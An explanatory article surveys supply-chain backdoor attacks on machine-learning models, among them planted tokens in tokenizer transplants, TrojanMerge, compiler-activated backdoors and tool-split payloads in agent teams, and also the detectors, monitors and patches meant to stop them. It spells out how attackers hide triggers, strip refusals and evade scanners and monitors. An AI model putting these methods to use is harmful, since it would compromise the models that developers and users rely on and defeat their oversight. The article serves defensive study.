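A language model stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it computes a hidden state, which is a vector that summarises the text so far, and favours tokens whose vectors have a large dot product with the hidden state.

Models from different families have different vocabularies. To combine two of them, a developer may have to give one model (the base) vectors for tokens that only the other (the donor) has. This step is called a tokenizer transplant. The merging toolkit mergekit includes a program for it, and the company Arcee used it in a model it released, SuperNova-Medius.

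Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, found a weakness in the usual way of doing this without further training. The method relies on tokens that both models share. It describes the donor's vector for a new token as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors for shared tokens, then applies the same weights to the base's vectors:

$$x_d\approx\sum_j\beta_j\,d_j,\qquad \hat x_b=\sum_j\beta_j\,b_j.$$

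Here $d_j$ and $b_j$ are the vectors of shared token $j$ in the donor and the base. If the donor's vector for "kitten" is roughly half "cat" and half "baby", the same mix of the base's vectors for "cat" and "baby" should give the base a sensible vector for "kitten".

The recipe can go wrong because the two models arrange their shared tokens differently. Suppose there are only two shared tokens and two dimensions. In the donor, their vectors are almost parallel, 8 degrees apart, and in the base they are perpendicular:

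$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=(0.99,\,0.14),\qquad b_1=(1,\,0),\quad b_2=(0,\,1).$$

With weights $(1,-1)$, the donor's vector is $d_1-d_2=(0.01,-0.14)$, which has length 0.14. The base's vector is $b_1-b_2=(1,-1)$, which has length 1.41, about ten times as long.

The direction matters too. If the base's hidden state is often close to $(3,-3)$, the new token's dot product with it is 6, compared with 3 and −3 for the two shared tokens, so the base will often choose the new token. In the donor, a hidden state of the same length can give the new token at most 0.6. Liu and colleagues call this difference "asymmetric realizability". An attacker who knows both models can look for weights that exploit it, then add one token with the corresponding vector to the donor and leave the donor's other weights unchanged.

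The researchers tested 65 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. They measured the emission rate, the share of generated answers that contain the planted token, on 256 prompts from each of three collections. One set of experiments used all 20 ordered pairs of five small models. In 10 of these pairs, the base's emission rate was at least 50% on one of the collections, while the donor's was at most 5% on all three. Another 3 pairs reached at least 20%. In the most extreme example, a base model produced the token in every answer to a set of mathematics problems, and the donor never produced it.

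The attack also worked with one donor, Gemma-2-2B, and many bases. Of 13 bases from five model families, 8 had an average emission rate above 99%, and 10 had one above 68%. The donor's rate did not exceed 3% on any collection. But each base needed its own planted vector, and the experiment used one at a time. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish one donor prepared for many popular bases. That donor would need several planted tokens, and a developer would transplant all of them, including those designed for other bases.

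Adding the token does not noticeably affect the donor's ordinary performance, as expected, since nothing else in the donor changes. One donor, Ministral-3B, is poor evidence for this, though. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed at 24%, but guessing gives 25%, so the score had little room to fall.

After the transplant, the token can be easy to notice. The table shows three pairs, with a coherence score from an automatic text-quality evaluator.

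| Base | Donor | Answers with the token | Share of all generated tokens | Coherence, original base | Coherence, clean transplant | Coherence, planted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Qwen2-0.5B | 100% | 100% | 0.999 | 0.778 | 0.624 |
| Ministral-3B | Qwen2-0.5B | 65.8% | 9.4% | 0.948 | 0.919 | 0.956 |
| Ministral-3B | Gemma-2-9B | 96.5% | 23.5% | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.832 |

The first base model produced only the planted token and still scored 0.624, so the evaluator is lenient. The other two gave mostly readable answers. The attacker chooses the text that the token stands for, so it could be an insult in the middle of a calculation or a harmless-looking tag at the end of an answer.

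Later changes to the base did not reliably remove the token. Merging the base with a clean model left the planted vector unchanged. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the training data. After training on mathematics problems, the average emission rate on other kinds of prompts stayed above 70%. On encyclopedia text, the average rate stayed above 87% whatever the training data.

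These results support the claim that the planted token is harmless in the donor, but the evidence that nobody can find it there is weaker. Magikarp, a scanner that looks for suspicious tokens, missed it in all 20 pairs, and its vector looked typical of the donor's vocabulary on a simple geometric measure. Liu and colleagues also prove that detectors that apply a threshold to one such measure are limited if the attacker can control its value. But the attacker designs the vector using only public models and a public transplant program, so a suspicious developer can run the same program on popular bases and read the resulting models' output. A developer who has the original donor can also see that the vocabulary has grown by one token.

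### Two models that become unsafe when merged

Merging usually weakens a backdoor. For example, averaging a backdoored model with a clean one halves the attacker's changes to the weights. The first attacks on merging were therefore meant to make backdoors survive it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these. BadMerging, from 2024, attacks image models with a trigger designed to keep working after a merge. Merge Hijacking, from 2025, gives a language model a backdoor triggered by particular words. Neither attack needs a dormant component, because the model the attacker publishes already has a backdoor.

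Li and colleagues built an attack, TrojanMerge, that is meant to have no effect until the merge. Its aim is to make the merged model comply with harmful requests. The attacker first estimates a change $\Delta W$ to the weights that would remove a model's tendency to refuse, then publishes two altered models. The changes subtracted from their weights, $\Delta U_1$ and $\Delta U_2$, must average to $\Delta W$. Any two such changes can be written as

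$$\Delta U_1=\Delta W+D,\qquad \Delta U_2=\Delta W-D,$$

so each model contains the whole harmful change together with a disguise $D$. The attacker chooses the disguise so that each model alone still treats harmful requests much as before. When a developer averages the two models, $D$ cancels and $\Delta W$ remains.

This also explains why the attack depends on how the developer weights the models. If the first has weight $x$ and the second $1-x$, the merged change is

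$$x\,\Delta U_1+(1-x)\,\Delta U_2=\Delta W+(2x-1)D.$$

In one experiment, the merged Mistral model gave harmful responses to 84.8% of harmful requests at $x=0.6$, where a fifth of the disguise remains, and to 46.9% at $x=0.9$, where four fifths remain.

The researchers tested pairs of models from three families. The table shows MMLU accuracy and the share of 520 harmful requests that received a harmful response, both before and after the alteration.

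| Model | Harmful responses | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, first model | 3.1% → 26.3% | 46.8% → 39.2% |
| Llama 2, second model | 8.1% → 29.0% | 51.7% → 41.5% |
| Llama 2, merged | 1.9% → 71.9% | 50.8% → 40.9% |
| Llama 3, first model | 1.0% → 23.3% | 65.6% → 57.1% |
| Llama 3, second model | 1.9% → 3.1% | 65.0% → 59.7% |
| Llama 3, merged | 3.1% → 81.0% | 65.2% → 58.2% |
| Mistral, first model | 25.0% → 23.1% | 64.1% → 48.1% |
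| Mistral, second model | 21.9% → 26.2% | 64.1% → 49.7% |
| Mistral, merged | 24.0% → 85.4% | 61.2% → 53.1% |

The merged models are clearly dangerous, and merging the unaltered models did not produce the same harm. But the claim that the altered models are safe on their own is only partly true. The rate of harmful responses rose by more than 20 percentage points in three of the six altered models. The other three stayed close to their original rates but lost between 5 and 16 points on MMLU, a loss that Li and colleagues describe as minimal degradation. No altered model preserved both its safety and its general ability, so anyone who could compare it with the original would have seen the damage. An attacker could avoid that comparison by presenting the altered model as a new one with no published scores.

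The attack worked with four merging methods, producing average harmful response rates between 73.6% and 79.4%. These rates are close to the highest an attacker could get, because the researchers searched for the most harmful merge settings wherever they had not specified them. A developer who scales down the combined changes or discards most of them gets a much safer model. When one method deleted 80% of the changes at random, the merged Llama 3 model gave harmful responses to 14.2% of requests. The developer also has to pick both of the attacker's models, since all the experiments merged the two altered models with each other.

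The researchers also tried a merging method that considers safety when setting the weights. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models. They count this as a failure of the defence, because the result no longer combines two models. The lopsided weights are also a useful warning, because they are easy to notice and the method avoided the dangerous mixture.

The merged model needs no trigger, so it misbehaves whenever someone makes a harmful request. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* classifies such a change as "safety alignment drift" rather than a triggered backdoor. The survey also reports that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety. If a newly assembled model stops refusing harmful requests, its developer therefore cannot conclude from this alone that a supplier is an attacker.

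### Stacked adapters that weaken each other

Combining compromised parts does not always make them more dangerous. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in adapters for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. With one of these adapters, the prompt "a photo of a car" produced a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produced a cat.

Ordinary data poisoning succeeded only about 5% of the time, because "car" and "cool car" have similar vectors and a small adapter cannot easily treat them differently. Training the adapter to move the trigger's vector close to that of "cat" raised the success rate to 99.8%.

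Users of such models often load several adapters at once, so the researchers stacked up to four backdoored ones. A higher CLIP score means the images match ordinary prompts better.

| Number of adapters | Object backdoors: attack success | Object backdoors: CLIP score | Style backdoors: attack success | Style backdoors: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
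| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

Attack success fell with every added adapter, especially for adapters that imitate an artistic style, and the images matched ordinary prompts less well, as measured by CLIP score. Each adapter changes the weights differently, and these changes can move the trigger's vector away from where the attacker put it. In TrojanMerge, by contrast, the attacker designs the two changes to work together. The drop in CLIP score may have little to do with the backdoors, since clean adapters may also interfere with each other, and Lyu and colleagues did not report a comparison with four clean adapters.

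Each of these adapters has a working backdoor before anyone stacks it, so none of them is dormant. Comparing the vectors for "car" and "cool car" in a single adapter is enough to reveal the anomaly.

### Harm divided among an agent team's tools

In a multi-agent system, a manager agent divides a task among several other agents, each with its own tools. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits a malicious program into numbered pieces and hides them in different tools. When an agent first calls one of these tools, the tool returns its normal result followed by an encrypted piece, which the agent stores in its memory. After the task, the attacker collects the pieces from the agents' memories, decrypts them, puts them in order and runs the program. In the experiments, the program copied synthetic private data to a file.

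The researchers tested five language models on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. The attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on one and 95% to 100% on the other. Task accuracy changed by −5 to +3 percentage points. For the largest drop, from 97% to 92%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, so these tests cannot rule out a modest loss. On a third, much harder benchmark, attack success fell to between 51% and 77% because the agents often failed to call the necessary tools.

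This attacker needs more access than a normal supplier has. The attacker writes the instruction that starts the task and words it so that the agent with the private data calls a particular tool. The attack almost never succeeded with the same tools and an ordinary instruction. The attacker must also be able to read the agents' memories and run code afterwards. Someone with that much access might be able to steal the data more simply.

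The study shows that the individual tools do no harm, but not that a reviewer would miss them. The encryption key is the user's instruction, so a tool cannot encrypt its piece until someone gives that instruction. Before then, the tool has to contain the readable piece and the encryption code, and a reviewer could find both in the source. A tester who only runs the tool could notice the unexplained string after its normal result. Zhu and colleagues leave defences to future work.

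In principle, an attacker can divide a message so that no piece reveals anything about it. Let $m$ be the message as a string of bits and $r$ an equally long string of coin tosses. One tool holds $r$ and another holds

$$m\oplus r,$$

where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $m$ wherever $r$ has a 1. Each string alone is perfectly random, so no analysis of one of them can recover any part of $m$, but combining them gives $(m\oplus r)\oplus r=m$. Even so, a reviewer might ask why a calculator needs a long random string. Weights are a better hiding place for a random-looking string because they already look random, but TrojanMerge shows the difficulty there: the disguise has to keep the model working, and it did so only partly.

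### One poisoned image and a compromised training library

Training software usually has a layer between the developer's code and the hardware. Outside suppliers write extensions for this layer, for example to speed up training on a certain chip. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension that works in combination with training data from a cooperating supplier.

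The data supplier adds an ordinary backdoor trigger and a faint noise-like pattern to an image. During training, the extension recognises the pattern and removes it, so the model learns the trigger but not the pattern. The extension then feeds the image to the model again in many later batches and increases the image's influence on the weights. The model trains as if a large part of the data were poisoned, although an audit of the dataset would find only one altered image.

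Without the extension, and with 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, a visible patch succeeded on 0.9% of triggered images and a subtle image warping succeeded on 10.1%. With the extension, both succeeded more than 97% of the time, even with a single poisoned image.

The gain is large, but the baseline is unusually low. The 2017 face recognition attack succeeded with a far smaller share of poisoned images and no help from the training software. So ordinary poisoning can work at low rates, depending on the trigger and the model. The extension improves on it by making success depend much less on either.

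This attack needs both parts. The extension does nothing to a dataset that lacks the pattern, and one poisoned image has almost no effect on ordinary training. The researchers also used the extension alone to sabotage training. After training, the backdoor is in the model's weights, and the attacker no longer needs the extension.

Five malware scanners did not flag it. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to the scanners' public rules, which do not yet cover this kind of software, so the result is weak evidence of what a purpose-built scanner or a careful code review would find. They argue that code review would be difficult because legitimate extensions also read and change the numbers used in training, and the training software rearranges its operations before running them. An extension has broad access in ONNX Runtime, the software used for the main experiments, but in TensorRT it receives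 only the inputs of its own operation.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Before running a model on a phone or another device, developers often compile it, which means translating it into fast machine code for that hardware. They may do this after they have finished checking the model. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor at this stage. The compiled program checks each input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. Because the backdoor does not use the model's weights, nobody can find it by examining the original model or its training data.

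The trigger always worked in their tests, and the backdoor did not change accuracy on clean inputs. One version defeated a filter for harmful text. Its trigger was a particular sequence of gaps between repetitions of the word "and", a sequence that never occurs in Wikipedia. There are about $9^7$ such sequences, or 4.8 million, so a tester who knew this type of trigger could try them all by machine. The version for images has $2^{300}$ possible triggers, far too many to search.

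Here the compiler is malicious and the model it compiles is clean. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a defender can reliably detect the backdoor only at the stage where the attacker inserts it. A line-by-line review of the compiler's source code could expose it, if the source is available. Finding it in the compiled program is much harder. In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. It also added three functions whose names hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who distributes finished programs could remove the names. *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (Schneier, 2022) quotes Ross Anderson, one of the researchers, as saying that developers must establish the origin of "the whole chain", including the software tools and the order of the training data.

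In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies a model that gains a working backdoor when a developer compiles it, even though the compiler has not been tampered with. This model closely fits the definition of a dormant component, because even the correct trigger has no effect before compilation.

The attack exploits rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits:

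$$(1000+4)+4=1000,\qquad 1000+(4+4)=1010.$$

Rounding removes each 4 separately in the first sum, but in the second the two 4s are added first, and their total of 8 is enough to round the result up. Compilers introduce tiny differences of this kind when they rearrange calculations to make them faster. In tests on ordinary models, the differences in output were at most about one in a million, and the predicted labels of 100 randomly chosen images never changed.

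The attacker magnifies such a difference by placing a threshold inside the network. When the trigger is present, the value compared with the threshold is just below it in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. The later layers then receive clearly different inputs, so the two models can give different answers.

The experiments covered six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. After compilation, the attack succeeded on every triggered input. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. On clean inputs, the original and compiled models always gave the same label, so comparing them on an ordinary test set would not have exposed the attack.

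These results are strong evidence that the model is harmless before compilation, but weaker evidence that nobody could recognise it as dangerous, because a detector designed for this attack could look for thresholds that are unusually sensitive to rounding. A developer can also compile the model and test the result, although compiled models often lack the gradient information that some detectors need.

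Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face and report "natural triggers" in 31 of them. They started with inputs whose two highest-scoring labels were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could change which label scored higher. They then reduced each input to the features responsible for the change. These weaknesses resemble adversarial examples more than backdoors, because nobody planted them and a near tie lets an attacker switch only between the two leading labels.

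### Testing the finished combination

Testing every possible combination of parts is impractical. A collection of 100 adapters contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each can be merged with different settings. But a developer only has to test the combination they intend to use, after the last transplant, merge or compilation.

A small test of that kind is enough to detect some of these attacks. If a planted token appears in half of a model's answers, the chance that ten independent answers all lack it is about 0.1%. The merged models in TrojanMerge comply with most harmful requests, so a short safety test would expose them. A compiled model with a backdoor, or a model trained with the malicious extension, would pass unless the test included the trigger.

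## Trials of methods for finding the compromised part

A developer may notice that an assembled system is compromised without knowing which component is the cause. A developer can also make the system safer without detecting the compromise or locating the component, for example by preventing an agent from sending files to unknown addresses.

A method that is good at detecting that a pipeline is compromised may be useless for finding the compromised part. If a monitor catches an agent uploading passwords, the cause could be the language model, one of its adapters, or a tool whose output misled the model. Detection also identifies the source only when a single part is in doubt, as when someone adds a downloaded adapter to a base model whose file matches the published original.

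The main methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the defender needs | What a positive result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a trigger | Usually the model's weights | The model, and perhaps its trigger |
| Finding outliers in activations | Internal activations for a set of inputs, some of them triggered | Particular inputs |
| Scanning weights | The weights, and often clean models of the same kind | A model or adapter |
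| Probing behaviour | The ability to run the part or system on chosen inputs | Whatever the defender ran |
| Monitoring | Logs of the running system, and usually examples of attacks | A run, or one step of it |

### Reconstructing a trigger

In an image classifier with a backdoor, one label is unusually easy to produce. Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, takes each label $k$ in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier $h$ give that label to nearly every image:

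$$\delta_k=\arg\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_1\quad\text{such that } h(x+\delta)=k \text{ for nearly all } x.$$

If most labels require a patch that covers a third of the image but "speed limit" requires only a small square, the square is probably close to a real trigger.

An encoder has no labels to search through. The defender could attach a classifier, but the attacker's target might not be among its classes. In a retriever, any of millions of passages could be the target, and a backdoor that only hides useful evidence has no fixed target.

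Many backdoored encoders give all triggered images nearly the same vector. DECREE, a detector for pretrained encoders, therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes the vectors of many different images alike. It divides the pattern's size by the largest possible size and classifies the encoder as backdoored if the result is below 0.1.

Liu and Zhang ran DECREE on altered versions of the encoders CLIP and EVA. It caught the white-square backdoor of *BadEncoder* in both. Their own attack, BadVision, produced results of 0.220 for CLIP and 0.498 for EVA, close to those of clean encoders. BadVision includes extra training on other faint patterns to defeat this kind of search, so the trial shows that an attacker who knows how DECREE works can evade it. The trial does not show how often DECREE would catch attackers who lack that knowledge.

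Comparing the altered encoder with the original would still expose BadVision. On clean images, the average cosine similarity between the two encoders' vectors was about 0.95 for CLIP and 0.85 to 0.88 for EVA, while an unaltered encoder would give 1.

In a language model, the trigger could be almost any string of text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which narrows the search by using the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation and collects the text it produces. It then picks out suspicious fragments and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough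 to activate the backdoor, so the scanner need not recover the trigger exactly.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from case to case, and the scanner found a working trigger in most of them.

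Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that its scanner needs the model's weights, may miss some kinds of backdoor, and was not tested on models that process images. The tests included models altered through LoRA adapters, so a developer could scan a model after adding two adapters, but a positive result would not show which one was responsible.

Triggers that are topics or situations are harder to recover than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. This result tests only the scanner's premise, since the full scanner also ranks and tests the fragments it finds. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the situation that causes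 a known harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Outliers in activations

The spectral signatures method looks for triggered inputs among ordinary ones. It collects the vector $h_i$ that the model computes for each input, finds the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most, and gives each input the score

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

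where $\bar h$ is the average vector. Suppose clean vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger moves a share $\varepsilon$ of them a distance $D$ in one direction. The variance in that direction is then

$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2.$$

If 5% of inputs contain the trigger and $D=6$, the variance is 2.7, so $v$ points along the trigger's direction. Triggered inputs score about 33 on average and clean ones about 1. If only 0.1% contain the trigger, the variance is 1.04, which is hard to tell from chance variation.

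A harmless difference between recordings can also hide the trigger. The speakers' gender did this when Fortier and colleagues tried activation clustering. If half the recordings are of men and half of women, and the two groups' vectors are 4 apart, the variance in that direction is 5, well above the trigger's 2.7.

Xu and colleagues found that light further training of an altered retriever moved a detector's score closer to chance, from 46.5 points away to 29.3, while the backdoor kept working.

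A defender who knows what misbehaviour to expect can train a classifier on the activations instead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites classifiers that detected when deliberately backdoored language models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, even when the classifiers' training examples did not reveal the trigger.

### Screening adapters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested two ways of screening adapters before use. The adapters turned a small Qwen model into a filter that labels messages as benign or as prompt injections (attempts to slip instructions to a language model). An attacker could get an injection past the filter by starting it with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Twenty-five poisoned examples in the training data were enough to make the trigger work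 every time. Accuracy on 116 clean messages was 95.7%, the same as without the poison.

The behavioural test puts phrases in front of messages and records how often each phrase changes the answer to "benign". It uses the average rate and how far the most effective phrase stands out from the rest. On 34 adapters, the AUROC was 100% when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger. When none did, the AUROC was about 92%, and the test detected 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters without a false alarm.

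The choice of phrases matters because the backdoor responded to particular words rather than to technical references in general. Any reference beginning with "RFC" triggered it about 96% of the time, but references to other standards in the same format triggered it only 17% of the time. With a Llama model as the base, the same training data produced a backdoor that responded to the word "per" instead, so a defender can't know in advance which word will trigger an adapter's backdoor.

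The weight test doesn't require any phrases. It measures how much the adapter changes each of the base model's weight matrices, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and computes the standard deviation of the results. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUROC fell to 65%, because the random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. (That comparison had only four clean adapters, so the figure is rough.)

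On the Llama model, the AUROC was 56%, although four other weight statistics separated the adapters perfectly. With only six adapters, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would have at least a 5% chance of doing the same. Thresholds also depended on adapter size. A threshold set for medium-sized Qwen adapters missed every backdoored small one and flagged every clean large one. A defender would need clean adapters of the same size and base model to set a new threshold. The behavioural threshold worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama without adjustment.

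Another weight scan is meant to identify the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed a rule for ranking every token in the vocabulary and applied it to triggers designed afterwards. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The rule recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the rule examines and filled those layers with other changes. Random noise was enough to hide the trigger in eight of these models, and the backdoor still worked every time. In another eight, the trigger still ranked first at some of the individual places the rule examines, so a better way of combining the measurements might recover it.

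### Monitoring a running system

A monitor can run until the trigger appears, but it must then detect the resulting behaviour. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 logs from agents based on six language models. Half of the logs came from simulated attacks. Each detector used 51 features of a log, such as how long steps took and how much data a tool returned.

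| Training data for the detector | Accuracy on the same model | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| Logs from all six models | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Logs from all six, labelled with the model's name | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Half the logs were attacks, so guessing would be right about half the time, and a detector trained on one model did no better than that on the others. Including the model's identity in the detector's input raised its score by less than a point, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on all six models. In the last two rows, the detector was trained on logs from every model it was tested on, so those results don't show how it would perform on a seventh. Each model ran on its provider's own servers, so differences in timing may come from the servers rather than the models.

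The simulated attacks were probably easier to detect than real ones, because Sanna checked that every attack log contained the harmful action and differed noticeably from normal logs on at least two features. Even so, Sanna estimates that if 1% of 10,000 daily sessions were attacks, the detector trained on all six models would flag about 93 of the 100 attacks and raise about 700 false alarms a day. About one alarm in eight would be real.

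In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor could detect an attack before it was complete. They rebuilt the attack of Zhu and colleagues, in which several tools leave encrypted pieces of a program in the agents' memories for the attacker to assemble after the run. They recorded 2,082 runs by teams of agents, using five language models and two sets of tools. In 1,101 runs no piece appeared, in 553 the pieces appeared but the program failed to assemble or run, and in 428 the attack succeeded.

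The main detector is a standard classifier applied to statistics of everything logged so far. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in runs that averaged 14. It almost never raised an alarm before the first piece of the attacker's program appeared. Early alarms are useful here because the attacker can't assemble the program until the run ends, so a system that controls access to the agents' memories could stop the attack. If the program were assembled during the run, the system would have less time to act, or none.

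The detector falsely flagged 1.1% of the runs in which no piece appeared. Among all runs labelled safe, including those where the attack failed, it flagged 27.6%. These rates imply that it flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. Most of the runs counted as false alarms were therefore failed attacks, which a developer would want to know about.

The detector relied heavily on encrypted text, which looks random and lengthens a tool's reply. A detector that read only one reply at a time did about as well, catching 93.7% to 100% of successful attacks. It can also help locate the compromised tool, because the log records which tool returned the suspicious reply.

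To remove the surface clues, the researchers rewrote the pieces as ordinary English words and hid the length of each reply from the detectors. With false alarms held to about 1%, the detector that read the whole log caught 44.4% of successful attacks, and the one that read single replies caught 30.4%. In a test with a looser threshold, hiding the length delayed the median first alarm from step 7 to step 12. The final piece had usually arrived by then, and only 22.3% of attacks set off an alarm before it did.

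Without these clues, the detector also transferred less well to new tools. The researchers trained it on runs with weather, news and geography tools and tested it on runs that searched a database. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. For the reworded pieces, F1 was 0.83 when the detector used length and 0.03 when it did not. A language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the logs scored 0.46 on the same kind of transfer, recovering part of the loss.

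General-purpose safety monitors did poorly even with the encrypted text. One flagged 91.8% of runs and was right 25.9% of the time, whereas always answering "safe" would have been right 79.4% of the time. The agents were doing their assigned tasks normally, so the monitors had little misbehaviour to detect.

### Replacing one component at a time

When a system fails on known inputs, a developer can swap each component for an independently made equivalent, rerun the inputs and compare the results. Suppose a help desk uses a retriever to find passages in product manuals, a translator to put them into the customer's language, and a language model to write the answer. A backdoor makes the retriever return irrelevant passages when a question contains "warranty". The developer doesn't know this, but has 40 logged questions that got bad answers and 40 similar ones that got good answers.

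The table gives invented results for combinations of old and new parts.

| Retriever | Translator | Language model | Bad answers to the 40 failed questions | Bad answers to the 40 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 36 | 2 |
| New | Old | Old | 4 | 3 |
| Old | New | Old | 35 | 2 |
| Old | Old | New | 12 | 2 |
| Old | New | New | 13 | 2 |
| New | New | Old | 4 | 3 |
| New | New | New | 3 | 2 |

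Rerunning the old system gives 36 bad answers instead of 40, because a language model's answers vary between runs. Without this rerun, the developer might credit a replacement with an improvement that was due to chance.

Replacing the translator makes almost no difference, and replacing the retriever removes nearly all the bad answers. But replacing the language model also removes two thirds of them, perhaps because the new model ignores irrelevant passages, so a developer who replaced the language model first might have wrongly blamed it.

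To find out which component is compromised, the developer puts each suspected component into an otherwise new system. The system gives 13 bad answers with the old retriever, 4 with the old language model, and 3 when everything is new. If the 13 include the same 3 questions that the entirely new system answers badly, the two systems differ on 10 questions, all in the same direction. The probability of this happening by chance is $2\times(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%.

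In the face recognition experiments of Le Roux and colleagues, replacing one clean liveness check with another stopped nearly all the landmark-shift attacks, although the backdoor was in the detector. An investigator who tried only that swap would wrongly conclude that the first liveness check was compromised.

Causal patching applies the same idea inside a model, by replacing some of the values the model computes as it runs. When Lelle did this in the middle and later layers of a backdoored adapter, replacing the output of one kind of matrix reduced the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%. Replacing the output of the matrices that the poison had changed most reduced it only to 10.0%, so the matrices with the largest weight changes did not have the largest effect on the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with backdoors that make them switch language, and warns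 that an internal feature that is active whenever the trigger appears may only respond to the trigger's text, or reflect a switch that the model has already made. The researchers therefore disabled features to see which ones affected the output.

Swapping components is easiest when they exchange text. A new encoder usually produces vectors that the old classifier can't use, so the developer has to retrain the classifier too, which changes two parts at once. In an agent, a new retriever also changes the later queries, so the runs with the old and new retrievers soon stop being comparable. The developer can avoid this by giving both retrievers the queries logged during the failed run. For a system with $k$ components, testing every combination of old and new parts requires $2^k$ versions, or 1,024 for ten components.

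If none of the inputs contains the trigger, all the combinations will perform about equally well and the test won't show which part is compromised. The developer could instead run two independent retrievers on all live questions and examine the cases where they disagree. But if the retrievers disagree on 5% of ordinary questions and the trigger appears in one question in 100,000, there will be about 5,000 harmless disagreements for every triggered question.

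The replacement must also be independent of the original. If two suppliers built their retrievers from the same compromised encoder, both retrievers may have the backdoor. Replacing one with the other would then leave the backdoor in place, and the developer would wrongly rule out the retriever as the source.

Dormant parts cause a different error. In the attack that Fernandez Arias and colleagues rebuilt, the program needs all four of its pieces, so replacing any one of the tools stops it. The developer may then remove that tool and keep the other three. With the model that gains a backdoor during compilation, switching compilers might remove the fault and lead the developer to blame a compiler that wasn't tampered with.

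### Making an adapter safer without finding its backdoor

LoRA-Patch (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a defence for someone who trusts the base model but doesn't know whether the adapter has a backdoor. It targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

The method first runs the base model on harmful and harmless requests and subtracts the average activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. The difference is a "refusal direction", which points roughly from ordinary answering towards refusing. The method then does the same for the model with the adapter. As this combined model runs, the patch pushes its activations in the last eight layers towards refusal, mostly along the base model's direction, without changing the weights.

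The table gives averages over five kinds of backdoor, with accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% |

Three other defences, including further training on clean data, left attack success above 70% in every case. LoRA-Patch lowered it to between 39% and 50%. On adapters trained for common-sense questions, however, LoRA-Patch only reduced attack success on Mistral from 78.6% to 71.1%.

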